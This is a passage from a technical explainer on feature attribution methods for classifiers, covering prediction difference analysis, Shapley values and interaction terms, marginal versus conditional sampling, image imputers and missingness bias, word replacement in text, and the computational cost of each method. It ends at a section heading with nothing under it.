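A feature's contextual score also simplifies to $f(x)$ minus the average of $f(x_j)$ over the other features, so one feature outranks another exactly when it predicts the class more strongly on its own. Gu and Tresp prefer their formula to plotting $f(x_i)$ directly because a probability can't be negative and so can't mark evidence against a class. But a contextual score is negative only if the other patches, each classified alone, average a higher probability than the whole image, which is practically impossible when the whole image's probability is 0.9999.

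For photographs, contextual PDA classifies a square patch as an image in its own right instead of averaging over all possible surroundings. The patch is cut from the original high-resolution photograph so that it does not become too blurry when enlarged to the size of a full input. Skipping the averaging makes contextual PDA far faster than ordinary PDA.

The shortcut assumes that the classifier can classify an object from a resized patch, whatever the object's size and position. Gu and Tresp therefore say the method is unsuitable for networks trained on centred objects, such as MNIST digits. The patch must also contain something recognisable. Patches of 20 by 20 pixels worked well in their tests, and smaller ones highlighted details such as the stripes on zebras' heads and the trunks of elephants.

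Contextual PDA has the opposite weakness to ordinary PDA. It can miss evidence that works only in combination. Suppose a classifier returns the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$ and ignores $x_3$, all three features are 1, and unknown features count as 0. No feature predicts the class alone, so every $R_{\setminus j}$ is 1 and all three features score 1, even the ignored $x_3$. Ordinary PDA gives the correct scores of 1, 1 and 0.

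In a photograph of a tiger, PDA marked the grass as relevant, while contextual PDA marked the tiger. Gu and Tresp suggest that saturation caused PDA's result, because removing part of the tiger barely changed the prediction and the small drops from removing grass then stood out. They may be right, but the contextual map cannot confirm it, because it would highlight a striped patch that the network can recognise alone, whether or not the network relied on that patch in the full photograph.

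### A zero score and an interaction term

For inputs of 0 and 1, the threshold function is the same as logical OR, which returns 1 if either input is 1. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (a co-inventor of PDA) had used OR to argue against methods that remove one feature at a time, because such methods make both features look irrelevant. Blücher and colleagues reply that PDA's zero is correct for removing one feature alone, because the other already determines the output. They assign the missing credit to an interaction term, which measures the part of the change from making both features unknown that neither single removal accounts for.

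Let $y$ and $z$ be the two features and $x$ the rest of the input. Capital letters mark features averaged over their plausible values. For regression, the interaction is the score for removing both features minus the scores for removing each alone:

$$I_{yz} = \bar m_{yz} - \bar m_y - \bar m_z = E[f(x,Y,z)] + E[f(x,y,Z)] - E[f(x,Y,Z)] - f(x,y,z).$$

In the threshold example, this is 1 + 1 − 0.75 − 1 = 0.25, the whole difference between the prediction and its average. Blücher and colleagues also give a "shielded" version, which scores each feature when the other is already unknown. Their results for OR follow, converted from quarters to decimals.

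| Input (y, z) | Remove y | Remove z | Interaction | Shielded y | Shielded z | Shielded interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| (1, 0) | +0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | +0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

In each row, the three ordinary scores add up to the output minus 0.75, and so do the three shielded scores. At (1, 1), learning either feature when neither is known raises the prediction by 0.25, so both features have positive shielded scores. The shielded interaction of −0.25 corrects for counting the same evidence twice. The same redundancy produces an interaction of +0.25 under the ordinary convention and −0.25 under the shielded one, so readers can't interpret the sign of an interaction without knowing which convention the map uses.

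Blücher and colleagues applied the logarithmic version for classifiers to MNIST digits. They picked the superpixel with the highest individual score and mapped its interaction with every other superpixel. For a 5, a characteristic blank area interacted strongly with the corner of ink that encloses it. In photographs of birds, the largest interactions were between superpixels that also had high individual scores, while randomly chosen superpixels interacted little.

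Starting from the highest individual scores saves a lot of computation but can miss redundant evidence, such as the two features in the threshold example, which both score zero. Testing pairs is also not enough when three or more features carry the same evidence, as is probably the case with zebra stripes. If the function is the largest of three features and all are 1, removing any two still leaves the output at 1, so every individual score and pairwise interaction is zero. Only the interaction among all three is non-zero, at 0.125.

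### How the scores are related

Functional ANOVA, a technique from statistics, puts all these scores on a common scale. It splits a prediction into an average, a term for each feature, a term for each pair, and so on:

$$f(x) = f_\varnothing + \sum_i f_i + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij} + \dots$$

The term $f_i$ is how far the prediction moves from its average when only feature $i$ is known. Each interaction term is whatever the smaller terms leave unexplained. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, use this split to define three scores. The pure effect is $f_i$ alone. The full effect adds every interaction that involves feature $i$, and this is the PDA score. The Shapley value lies between them, since it adds an equal share of each interaction, half of a pair's term and a third of a triple's:

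$$\text{PDA}_i = \sum_{S \ni i} f_S, \qquad \phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{f_S}{|S|}.$$

The table compares OR with AND, which returns 1 only if both features are 1, and XOR, which returns 1 only if exactly one feature is 1. Each feature is again 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the scores in the last three columns are the same for both features.

| Function and input | Output minus average | Interaction | Pure effect | Shapley value | PDA |
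|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR at (1, 1) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| AND at (1, 1) | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| XOR at (1, 0) | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In OR, redundant evidence makes the interaction between the features negative, and PDA subtracts the full interaction from both features' scores. In AND, both features are needed, so the interaction is positive and PDA counts it twice. The two PDA scores then add up to 1, although only 0.75 needs explaining. When contextual PDA averages over the unknown features, it ranks features by their pure effect, so it finds the redundant evidence in OR but misses all the evidence in XOR.

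The three scores can disagree about the sign in real models too. Fumagalli and colleagues explained a language model's positive rating of the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect because, by itself, it counted as a sign of a bad review. Its Shapley value and full effect were positive because it had strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable".

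Shapley values lose information by sharing interactions equally among features. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, argue that these values cannot distinguish features that work together from features that are redundant. For example, the function $0.5 + 0.25(x_1 + x_2)$ has the same output at (1, 1) and the same average as OR, and each feature's Shapley value is 0.125 in both cases. Yet its features are not redundant, because setting either to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.75. PDA gives each feature 0.125 for this function and 0 for OR, so it distinguishes the two functions here.

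As a practical check, Enouen and Liu suggest training a model that only adds up a separate function of each feature. If it matches the original model's accuracy, interactions probably matter little and the Shapley values are generally trustworthy. They find a large accuracy gap for image networks, so the Shapley values of pixels call for more caution.

### Redundancy in the data

Features can also carry the same evidence because they are correlated in the data, even if the model's output is not saturated. For example, a model might compute $x_1 + x_2$ on data where the two features are always equal. Conditional PDA replaces each feature with the value implied by the other, which is the value it already has, so both features score 0. The gradient avoids this problem because it is 1 for each feature. Shapley values based on the conditional distribution divide the credit evenly, though the choice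 between conditional and marginal averaging can change Shapley values greatly.

Blücher and colleagues see the tendency towards zero as a sign of reliability, because the model must respond to a feature for conditional PDA to give it a non-zero score, whereas a Shapley value may come partly from correlation. An experiment by Fumagalli and colleagues supports their concern. They used four features, one of which was noise that the target did not depend on. When every pair had a correlation of 0.9, conditional averaging gave the noise feature as high a pure effect as the three relevant ones. The full effects, which correspond to PDA, were small for all four, because the other three features could stand in for whichever one was missing. With strongly correlated features, one therefore has to choose between a score that may credit an unused feature and a score that may be close to zero for useful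 ones.

### Choosing a remedy for saturation

The number of redundant copies affects the remedies differently. The table gives the scores for $\min(1, \text{sum of features})$ when all features are 1, with two and three copies of the evidence.

| Method | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|
| PDA, one feature | 0 | 0 |
| PDA, two features removed together | 0.25 | 0 |
| Highest-order interaction | 0.25 | 0.125 |
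| Shapley value, each feature | 0.125 | 0.042 |
| Integrated gradients from zero, each feature | 0.5 | 0.333 |

The simplest change to PDA is to use larger patches. The scores still mean the same thing, and removing all the copies at once shows how much the prediction depends on them together. But the patch has to cover every copy, and a square that covered both zebras would also cover the grass between them. PredDiff's formulas allow any group of pixels, including separate ones, but someone has to know which pixels to group. The whole group also gets a single score, which does not show how each part contributed.

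Interaction terms provide that detail. A zero for each feature and 0.25 for the pair describe OR exactly, which a single score per feature cannot do. With enough terms, PDA also satisfies completeness, because all the main effects and interactions add up to the prediction minus its average. But the number of terms roughly doubles with each extra feature, so in practice one has to stop at pairs or triples. An interaction is also hard to draw on a heat map, because it belongs to two places.

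Using the Shapley value doesn't require knowing in advance which features are redundant. Fumagalli and colleagues list the four conditions that uniquely determine it: the scores add up to the total, features with identical roles get equal scores, a feature that never matters gets zero, and the scores for a sum of models are the sums of the individual models' scores. However, the scores don't show which features are redundant, because a weak necessary feature and a strong replaceable one can receive the same score. The Shapley value also takes more computation than PDA and relies on less realistic images.

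Blücher and colleagues compared sampled Shapley values with PDA on a known formula with 25 features, 10 of them relevant. With 600 model evaluations, PDA's scores separated relevant from irrelevant features with an accuracy of 0.925, against 0.801 for the Shapley values, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This favours PDA when computation is limited. However, the formula was a sum of squares and products with no saturation, so the test did not cover the case where PDA performs worst.

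Path integration needs only gradients, and it can credit saturated features because it starts where the output has not yet levelled off. DeepLIFT also assigns 0.5 to each feature of the threshold function. When a function returns the smaller of two inputs, DeepLIFT's basic rule and integrated gradients both give all the credit to the smaller input. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* describes this as misleading and adds a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately to approximate Shapley values more closely.

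The scores from path integration depend on the reference and the path, and they don't show whether removing a feature would change the actual prediction. Saturation can also return along the path itself, a problem that *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) addresses. The usual argument for path integration relies on the steep part of the path dominating the scores, and *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) examines whether it does. The steep part need not dominate, because individual pixels can have nonzero slopes even where the output is flat. Suppose two pixels both rise from 0 to 1 over the whole path, and over the last half one has a slope of +3 and the other a slope of −3. The output does not change in that half, but those slopes add 1.5 to one pixel's score and subtract 1.5 from the other's.

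## What should replace a removed feature?

Every removal score depends on what replaces the removed part. PDA's formula requires values from the conditional distribution, the 2008 version used the marginal distribution, and many image methods fill the gap with a colour. Changing the replacement can reduce a large score to zero, even in a model simple enough to understand completely.

### A feature and its copy

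Suppose a model has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs $x_1$. In the data, $x_2$ is always a copy of $x_1$, and both are 0 or 1 with equal chance. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use this example to argue about Shapley values in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, but it applies equally to PDA. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1.

With marginal sampling, PDA replaces $x_1$ with 0 half of the time, so the average output is 0.5 and $x_1$ scores 0.5. Replacing $x_2$ never changes the output, so $x_2$ scores 0. With conditional sampling, PDA draws $x_1$ given $x_2 = 1$, which always returns its original value of 1. Both features then score 0.

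For the conditional Shapley value, the expected output is 0.5 when neither feature is known. It rises to 1 once either is known, because each feature determines the other. The first feature added therefore contributes 0.5 and the second contributes nothing, so each scores 0.25 when averaged over both orders.

| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDA, marginal | 0.5 | 0 | Effect of overwriting this input with typical values |
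| Shapley value, marginal | 0.5 | 0 | The same effect, averaged over orders |
| PDA, conditional | 0 | 0 | Information this feature adds to all the others |
| Shapley value, conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 | Information this feature adds, averaged over orders |

The model uses only $x_1$, so overwriting $x_2$ with any value leaves its output unchanged. Yet someone who knew only $x_2$ could predict the output perfectly, so $x_2$ carries as much information about the output as $x_1$ does. Once either value is known, the other adds no further information. Much of the dispute over sampling is about which of these facts an explanation should include.

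### The argument for marginal sampling

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017 and defined it with conditional averages. These are hard to compute, so they assumed that the features were independent and sampled the removed ones from the marginal distribution, as the first version of PDA had done. Aas and colleagues (2019) treated this assumption as a source of error. If the definition uses the expected prediction given the known features, ignoring correlations between features gives the wrong number, and the remedy is to estimate the conditional distribution better.

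One of their methods weights the data points by how closely they resemble the input being explained. It measures the distance $d$ between each data point and the input, using only the known features, and gives the data point a weight of $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$. It then fills in the unknown features from each data point in turn and takes the weighted average of the predictions. With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the default in their software, a data point at a distance of 0.5 has a weight of 0.29, and one at a distance of 1 has a weight of 0.007.

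Janzing and colleagues think that this improves the wrong thing, because the marginal shortcut was the right definition all along. They treat the inputs of a model as causes of its output, whatever the causal relations among the real things that the inputs describe. To find the effect of a cause, one sets it to a value and leaves everything else to vary as it normally does. In Judea Pearl's notation for such interventions, where $T$ is the set of known features and $\bar T$ the rest, this gives

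$$E[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_{\bar T})],$$

and the average on the right uses the marginal distribution of the other features. Merely observing $x_2 = 1$ is different, because the observation also changes what one expects of $x_1$. Conditional Shapley values therefore credit $x_2$ with an effect that belongs to $x_1$.

They back this up with linear models, for which they take the correct score of feature $j$ to be $\alpha_j(x_j - E[X_j])$, its coefficient times its distance from the mean. In 1,000 runs with three correlated features, one of which had a coefficient of zero, the marginal Shapley values were closer to these scores than the conditional ones. The same happened with ten features and with smartphone motion data. But for a linear model, this score is the marginal Shapley value, so the marginal version could be wrong only through sampling error. The experiments show how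 far conditional values can differ from the effect of setting an input, but they are unlikely to persuade someone who wanted to measure information instead.

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), by Sundararajan and Najmi, adds the practical objection that conditional Shapley values are highly sensitive to sparse data. Suppose the features are measured so precisely that no two people in a dataset share a value. Then the only person who matches a patient's exact blood pressure is that patient. Knowing any single feature fixes the prediction, so every feature gets an equal share of the total, regardless of how the model uses it. Smoothing the data avoids this, but the scores then depend on the amount of smoothing.

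### The argument for conditional sampling

Marginal sampling runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur, such as (0, 1) in the copied-feature example. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, where a record that says "never married" can receive the relationship "husband" from another person's record. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show the same problem with handwritten digits, where combining pixels from different images produces an image that resembles no digit. A network has not been trained on such inputs, so its output for them may be arbitrary.

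Their more interesting argument is that many different formulas describe the same behaviour on real data. Replace the model $x_1$ with

$$g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 5(x_2 - x_1).$$

The bracket is zero whenever $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$, so $g$ gives the same output as the original model on every input that can occur. At (1, 1), marginal PDA now gives $x_1$ a score of −2 and $x_2$ a score of 2.5. The conditional scores remain at (0, 0) and the conditional Shapley values at (0.25, 0.25). Frye and colleagues conclude that conditional values reflect a feature's information content, while marginal values reflect the model's algebra.

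A defender of marginal sampling could reply that $g$ does differ from the original model. The difference would matter if a sensor failed and $x_2$ stopped being a copy. So the argument against marginal sampling is strongest when the model will only be used on data like its training data.

Frye and colleagues also show how marginal values can hide a dependence on a sensitive attribute. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The fine-tuned network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data, but its marginal Shapley value for sex, averaged over the dataset, was zero. The conditional values were similar for both networks. Presumably the fine-tuned network had learned to infer sex from other columns. The marginal value correctly shows that changing the entry for sex would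 have no effect, but an auditor who wants to know whether predictions still correlate with people's sex needs the conditional value.

Frye and colleagues also tested explanations on artificial data for detecting outliers. In 99% of the points, 20 features were noisy readings of a single hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value. A detector called an isolation forest separated the two groups perfectly. An explanation counted as correct if the first five features had the five highest scores. The marginal Shapley values failed for a quarter of the outliers even with almost no noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional values failed far less often.

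This happened because marginal sampling kept mixing readings of 0 with readings of 1, which created new outliers. The detector was arguably right to flag these mixtures, but its responses to them masked how unusual the original point was. This is good evidence that marginal Shapley values can be a poor guide to why a particular input is unusual. However, that question is about patterns in the data, so it favours conditional sampling from the start.

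Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, go further than Frye and colleagues and accept an attribution only if it comes from unmodified data. They grant that methods with synthetic inputs show how the model behaves across its entire input space, but they think this has few practical uses. Their own method compares how common a feature's value is among the data points that the classifier assigns to the predicted class with how common it is among all the others. In the copied-feature example, with plain frequencies, the value 1 occurs in all of the first group and none of the second, so both features score 1. The method gives full credit to the copy that the classifier ignores because it measures a feature's association with the prediction and cannot show whether the classifier relies on it.

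Other methods compromise between these approaches. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) actively sets each feature but also counts its indirect effects through other features. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, the scores at (1, 1) are (0.5, 0), and if $x_2$ causes $x_1$, they are (0.25, 0.25). This is appealing for medical records when the causal relations are known. It would change little for photographs, because neighbouring pixels share a cause in the scene rather than causing one another, so setting one would leave the others at their usual values. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes JBshap, a score whose axioms refer to both the model and the data.

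Researchers also differ in which replacement they use in practice. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes conditional Shapley values as the standard choice. In *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, Alkhatib and Lowry (2025) list marginal sampling, conditional sampling and a fixed replacement as the common options, and choose the fixed replacement because it is simple and works with many attribution methods.

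### Which of these objections apply to PDA

The main objection to conditional Shapley values is that they can give a nonzero score to a feature the model ignores. PDA cannot do this when it removes one feature at a time, because all the other features keep their actual values. If the model ignores $x_i$, every replacement gives the original output and the score is exactly 0, whichever distribution the replacements come from. The causal objection doesn't apply either, because only $x_i$ changes and its score therefore can't include another feature's effect. The sampling distribution only determines which alternative values PDA compares with the actual one.

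For images, this guarantee applies to each patch as a whole, so a pixel that the network ignores can still get a nonzero score if a neighbour in the same patch is influential.

Sparse data is a worse problem for PDA than for Shapley values. PDA always conditions on all the remaining features, and the more features one conditions on, the fewer data points match. With exact matching, the only match would usually be the input itself, so every score would be 0. PDA therefore needs a model of the conditional distribution, and its scores are only as good as that model.

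Sundararajan and Najmi also criticise methods that average over data because these can give different scores to features with identical roles. Suppose the output is $x_1 + x_2$, where each feature is 1 or 2, and $x_1$ is 2 in 90% of cases while $x_2$ is 2 in 10%. At (2, 2), both PDA and the Shapley value give $x_1$ a score of 0.1 and $x_2$ a score of 0.9. Janzing and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, because a rare value does more to explain why the output is above average.

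PDA would not help with the census problem. If the second network ignores the entry for sex, PDA gives that entry a score of 0 under any kind of sampling. With conditional sampling, PDA might also give it a score close to 0 for the first network, since an entry such as "husband" reveals the person's sex. Finding a dependence on sex that runs through other columns requires removing those columns too.

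Conditional PDA can still give a score of zero to a feature that the model uses, like $x_1$ in the copied-feature example. Running PDA with both marginal and conditional sampling helps identify such features. A feature that scores 0.5 under marginal sampling and 0 under conditional sampling is used by the model but made redundant by the other features, while an ignored feature scores 0 under both. Blücher and colleagues always present both results in their PredDiff experiments to give readers an impression of how much the choice matters. The comparison is less clear for a network that behaves erratically on unlikely feature combinations, because the marginal score may reflect this behaviour and reveal little about how the network treats real data.

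### Filling the gap in a photograph

Nobody knows the true conditional distribution of a patch of pixels, so any image imputer can leave some of the removed content behind or add something new.

| Imputer | What fills the gap | What it can add or leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed colour | Grey, black or the dataset's average colour | A uniform surface with sharp edges, and the outline of the removed part |
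| Blur | A blurred copy of the same region | The original colours and coarse shapes |
| Noise | Random pixel values | A texture found in no photograph |
| Training-image patch | A region of another photograph | Parts of other objects, and a visible seam |
| Gaussian patch | A random sample that fits the nearby pixels | Cloudy texture without recognisable objects |
| Classical inpainting | Surrounding pixels extended inwards | Smears of the surrounding colours |
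| Generative inpainting | New content painted by a neural network | The removed object again, or a different one |

Blurring avoids hard edges, but it removes only fine detail. A blurred orange is still round and orange, so the output of a network that recognises oranges by colour would barely change, and the map would understate the evidence there. Noise destroys the colour and the shape, but the network may treat the noise itself as evidence. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that a classifier of handwritten digits can classify pure noise with 91% confidence.

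Patches from other photographs are samples from the marginal distribution. Each patch looks natural by itself, but it does not match its surroundings and may add evidence for another class. If a patch showing part of a duck replaces a dog's head, the probability of "dog" falls partly because of the duck. Averaging over many patches spreads the added evidence over many classes, but the individual patches still do not match their surroundings.

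The Gaussian model in PDA's algorithm conditions on the frame around the patch, so its samples match the local colours. A Gaussian only describes how pairs of pixels vary together, so it can fill in a sky or a wall but not an eye or a feather. The frame is also only two pixels wide, which is too little context to identify the patch as part of a cockatoo. Classical inpainting is similarly limited because it extends the surrounding pixels inwards by a fixed rule. It always produces the same result, whereas the marginalisation formula requires a distribution over possible replacements.

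Neural networks that fill in missing regions can use the whole image. Chang and colleagues (2019) and Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) introduced generative inpainting to attribution to make the altered images more realistic. Diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, now produce the most convincing fills.

Such a model may put the removed evidence back. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.95, and we remove the dog's head. With the body still visible, the inpainting model will usually paint another dog's head. If eight of ten fills do so and keep the probability at 0.95, while the other two lower it to 0.3, the average is 0.82 and the head's score is the difference, 0.13. A grey square that lowers the probability to 0.4 would give a score of 0.55. The low score is correct under conditional sampling, because the body makes a dog's head very likely, as in the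 copied-feature example. But it would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the network uses the head.

Qiu and colleagues also object to generative inpainting because a fill that looks plausible to people may still lie outside the distribution of real images. They also question whether replacing a feature with synthetic content is the same as removing it. They instead keep the simple imputers but give less weight to altered images that look abnormal. A separate network compares each image's internal features with those typical of each class and produces a score $s$, which is 1 if the image is at least as typical as the original and 0 if it is no more typical than a completely grey one. They then multiply the class probability by $s$, so a probability of 0.8 with an $s$ of 0.5 becomes 0.4.

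This seems suited to a method like RISE, which adds up predictions, because an overconfident prediction on a strange image contributes less. It could give misleading results in a method that just subtracts the new probability from the original. For example, covering an irrelevant patch might leave the probability at 0.9 but make the image look odd, with $s = 0.5$. The adjusted probability would then be 0.45, and the patch would appear to matter.

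Researchers can sometimes avoid guessing the replacement. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, use datasets in which each picture combines a separate foreground and background, such as a bird pasted onto a lake. They can replace the background without changing any pixel of the bird, and they discard pairs of images with obvious editing artefacts. This gives much cleaner comparisons than any imputer can, but it does not work for ordinary photographs, whose foreground and background are not stored separately.

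### Missingness bias

ResNet-50 labelled the flatworm picture as a crossword puzzle once parts of it were missing. This is an example of what Jain and colleagues call missingness bias. The way the missing parts are represented systematically shifts the network's predictions towards certain classes, whatever those parts contained.

The bias tends to make the evidence for the true class look stronger than it is. Suppose the lost content alone would lower a probability from 0.9 to 0.8, and the edges of the square lower it further to 0.6. The score is then 0.3 instead of 0.1. This would affect the ranking of patches less if every square had the same side effect, but the effect probably varies with the surroundings, since a grey square stands out far more on a white wall than on a grey pavement.

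Second, it creates false evidence against the classes that the squares resemble. Suppose covering any patch raises the probability of "maze" from 0.001 to 0.05. Every patch then scores about −5.7 bits on the map for "maze", as though the whole scene were strong evidence against that class.

Removal methods and gradient methods can both mislead when a network behaves unreliably on off-distribution inputs. Removal methods can mislead because they run the network on such inputs, and gradient methods can because a gradient includes slopes in directions that lead to them.

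### Measuring how well a network copes with an imputer

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) propose a score for comparing imputers on a particular network. They remove superpixels in random order and track the probability of the class that the network predicted for the intact image. The R-OMS score ("reference out-of-model-scope", where the reference is the original image) is this probability averaged over all stages of removal and many random orders. A high score means that the network can still use what remains of the image. For example, if the probability is 0.9 with a quarter of the image removed, 0.6 with half removed and 0.3 with three quarters removed, the average over these three stages is 0.6.

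A simpler measure would be the network's confidence in whichever class it ranks first, but missingness bias makes that unreliable. A network that classifies a half-covered dog as a checkerboard with 90% confidence would score highly, although it no longer recognises the dog. The R-OMS score avoids this problem because it tracks only the original class.

The study compared five imputers: the dataset's average colour, a single colour taken from the image, patches from training images, classical inpainting and a diffusion model. It also varied the network and the number and shape of the superpixels. The table gives the typical spread in the R-OMS score when only one of these choices changes.

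| Choice | Variation in R-OMS |
|---|---|
| Imputer | 0.188 |
| Number of superpixels | 0.074 |
| Network | 0.055 |
| Shape of superpixels | 0.037 |

Blücher and colleagues found that the imputer mattered more than three times as much as the network. The exact ratio depends on what they compared, because they deliberately included extreme imputers, from a plain colour to a diffusion model, and tested only a few networks. A study that used only grey, black and the average colour would probably have found that the imputer mattered less.

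The diffusion model consistently had the highest scores, while patches from training images made confidence fall steeply. Blücher and colleagues attribute this fall to the patches contradicting the original content around them. Marginal sampling has this drawback for images even when each replacement is a piece of a real photograph.

When plain colours covered parts of the image, a standard ResNet-50 became unreliable, but a ResNet-50 trained with a newer procedure, which alters the training images more heavily, still recognised the correct class with much of the image covered. It had apparently learned to ignore uniform patches. People therefore cannot judge by eye whether an imputer is suitable, because a particular network may correctly classify an image that looks absurd to them.

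Imputers that used plain colours or training-image patches worked better with large superpixels, while the two inpainting methods worked better with small ones, whose contents are easier to guess. PDA uses small patches, which favours inpainting. Plain colours scored higher when the superpixels followed the outlines of objects, perhaps because the covered object's outline remained visible, as it did for the sunglasses and obelisks.

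That last result reveals a weakness of the score. R-OMS measures how much information about the original image the network can still use, whether it comes from the parts that remain or from traces of the parts that were supposed to be removed. An imputer that put back the original pixels would score very well but be useless. The diffusion model's high score may partly reflect how well it repaints the missing objects.

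Better evidence for the diffusion model comes from a vision transformer that can leave out patches entirely. Blücher and colleagues found that filling the gaps with the diffusion model gave R-OMS scores and network activations similar to those from leaving the patches out. Because an omitted patch cannot contain repainted evidence, this suggests that repainting was not the main reason for the high scores, at least on that network.

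PDA removes only one small patch at a time, whereas R-OMS averages over every stage from an intact image to a completely covered one, so the imputer probably changes PDA's predictions by less than 0.188. But the scores of single patches are also small, so even a slight artefact can change the map. The imputer can also change which attribution method performs best in a pixel-flipping test.

### Networks that accept missing inputs

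A network that could handle missing parts would not need an imputer. A vision transformer comes close, because it can run on only some of an image's patches. The masking technique that Balasubramanian and Feizi tested similarly keeps the covered region out of a convolutional network's calculations.

Another approach is to train the network on partly covered images, so that it learns to treat a covered patch as missing information. Blücher and colleagues note that this can remove the bias but takes a lot of computation. The training also changes the network. If a hospital wants to know why its existing classifier flagged a scan, an attribution map of a newly trained classifier may not answer the question.

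One can avoid this by leaving the original network unchanged and training a second one to imitate it, as Frye and colleagues do for Shapley values. The second network receives inputs with randomly chosen features masked and learns to predict the original network's output for the complete input. If training minimises the squared error, the best possible prediction is the conditional average, which is the original network's average output given the visible features. Frye and colleagues report good performance and stability, but say that the approach is less flexible than training a generative model to supply the missing values.

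In the copied-feature example, training with masks gives $x_1$ the same score as conditional sampling, 0. A network that often sees $x_1$ masked during training will learn to get the answer from $x_2$, so masking $x_1$ leaves the output at 1. The score is correct for the new network, which uses $x_2$ when $x_1$ is masked, but the original model never used $x_2$.

The depth at which a feature is removed also matters. Wang and Lu replaced a visual cue's internal representation, layer by layer, with the representation from a matching image without the cue. In early layers, this undid most of the cue's effect on the prediction. Beyond a certain depth, the replacement had little effect because information about the cue had spread to other positions. Removing a patch's representation late in a network can therefore underestimate how much the patch contributed.

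### Replacing words

Replacing a removed feature is in some ways easier in text than in images, because each position holds one of a limited number of words. Kim and colleagues (2020) and Harbecke and Alt (2020) applied PDA's approach to text with a masked language model as the imputer. Such a model learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides, so it directly estimates the conditional distribution that the marginalisation formula requires. Blücher and colleagues mention that PDA is called "input marginalisation" in language processing.

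Suppose a classifier gives "The film was terrific" a 0.98 probability of being positive. To score the last word, one hides it and uses a language model to generate candidate replacements.

| Candidate | Probability from the language model | Classifier's probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| great | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| bad | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| terrible | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The weighted average is 0.59, so "terrific" scores 0.39 as a difference in probability, or about 5.1 bits as a weight of evidence. Every altered sentence is grammatical. Deleting the word would leave "The film was", and a classifier's output for that fragment is hard to interpret.

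Predictable words have the same problem as copied features. If "York" is removed from "a flight to New York", a language model will almost always fill in "York" again after "New", so the word gets a score close to zero even if the classifier depends on it. Removing the whole name avoids this, but someone has to decide which words belong together, as with PDA's patches, and the number of possible replacements grows rapidly with the length of the phrase.

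For large language models, a simpler procedure is to delete part of the prompt and run the model again. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, do this to find which parts of a prompt affected the answer. In one example, a multiple-choice question includes "Hint: B", and they check whether the answer changes without the hint. They use such results as the ground truth when training language models to describe what influenced an answer.

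Deleting a hint from a prompt makes more sense than deleting part of a photograph, because a language model accepts inputs of different lengths and a prompt without the hint is still an ordinary prompt. Conditional sampling would also be harder to set up, because most large language models predict each token only from those before it, and so their probabilities do not directly show what could fill a gap in the middle of a text.

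Deleting a single word can still make a sentence ungrammatical or reverse its meaning. Removing "not" from "The film was not good" leaves a normal, in-distribution English sentence, but the comparison is now between a negative review and a positive one. A masked language model would instead consider "not", "very", "really" and other candidates for that position, and the score would depend on the probability it assigned to each. For a hint or an entire document, deletion is usually the more natural choice, because people want to know what the answer would have been without it.

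## How much computation does each family need?

Counting how many times a method runs the network is a better way to compare methods than timing them, because the count doesn't depend on the computer. A forward pass turns an image into predictions. Gradient methods also need backward passes, each of which usually takes one to two times as long as a forward pass.

A 10 × 10 pixel square fits in 215 × 215 = 46,225 positions in a 224 × 224 pixel image. With 10 samples at each position, PDA needs 462,250 forward passes, plus one for the intact image.

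| Method and settings | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| PDA, every position, 10 samples | 462,250 | 0 |
| Occlusion, every position | 46,225 | 0 |
| PDA, every fifth position, 10 samples | 18,490 | 0 |
| Contextual PDA, every fifth position | 1,849 | 0 |
| PDA, 50 superpixels, 10 samples | 500 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, 20 to 300 steps | 20 to 300 | 20 to 300 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 noisy copies | 50 | 50 |
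| Gradient saliency | 1 | 1 |

Unlike PDA, gradient saliency needs another backward pass for each additional class. But maps for all 1,000 ImageNet classes take only one forward and 1,000 backward passes, far fewer than PDA needs for a single map.

### Old and new timings

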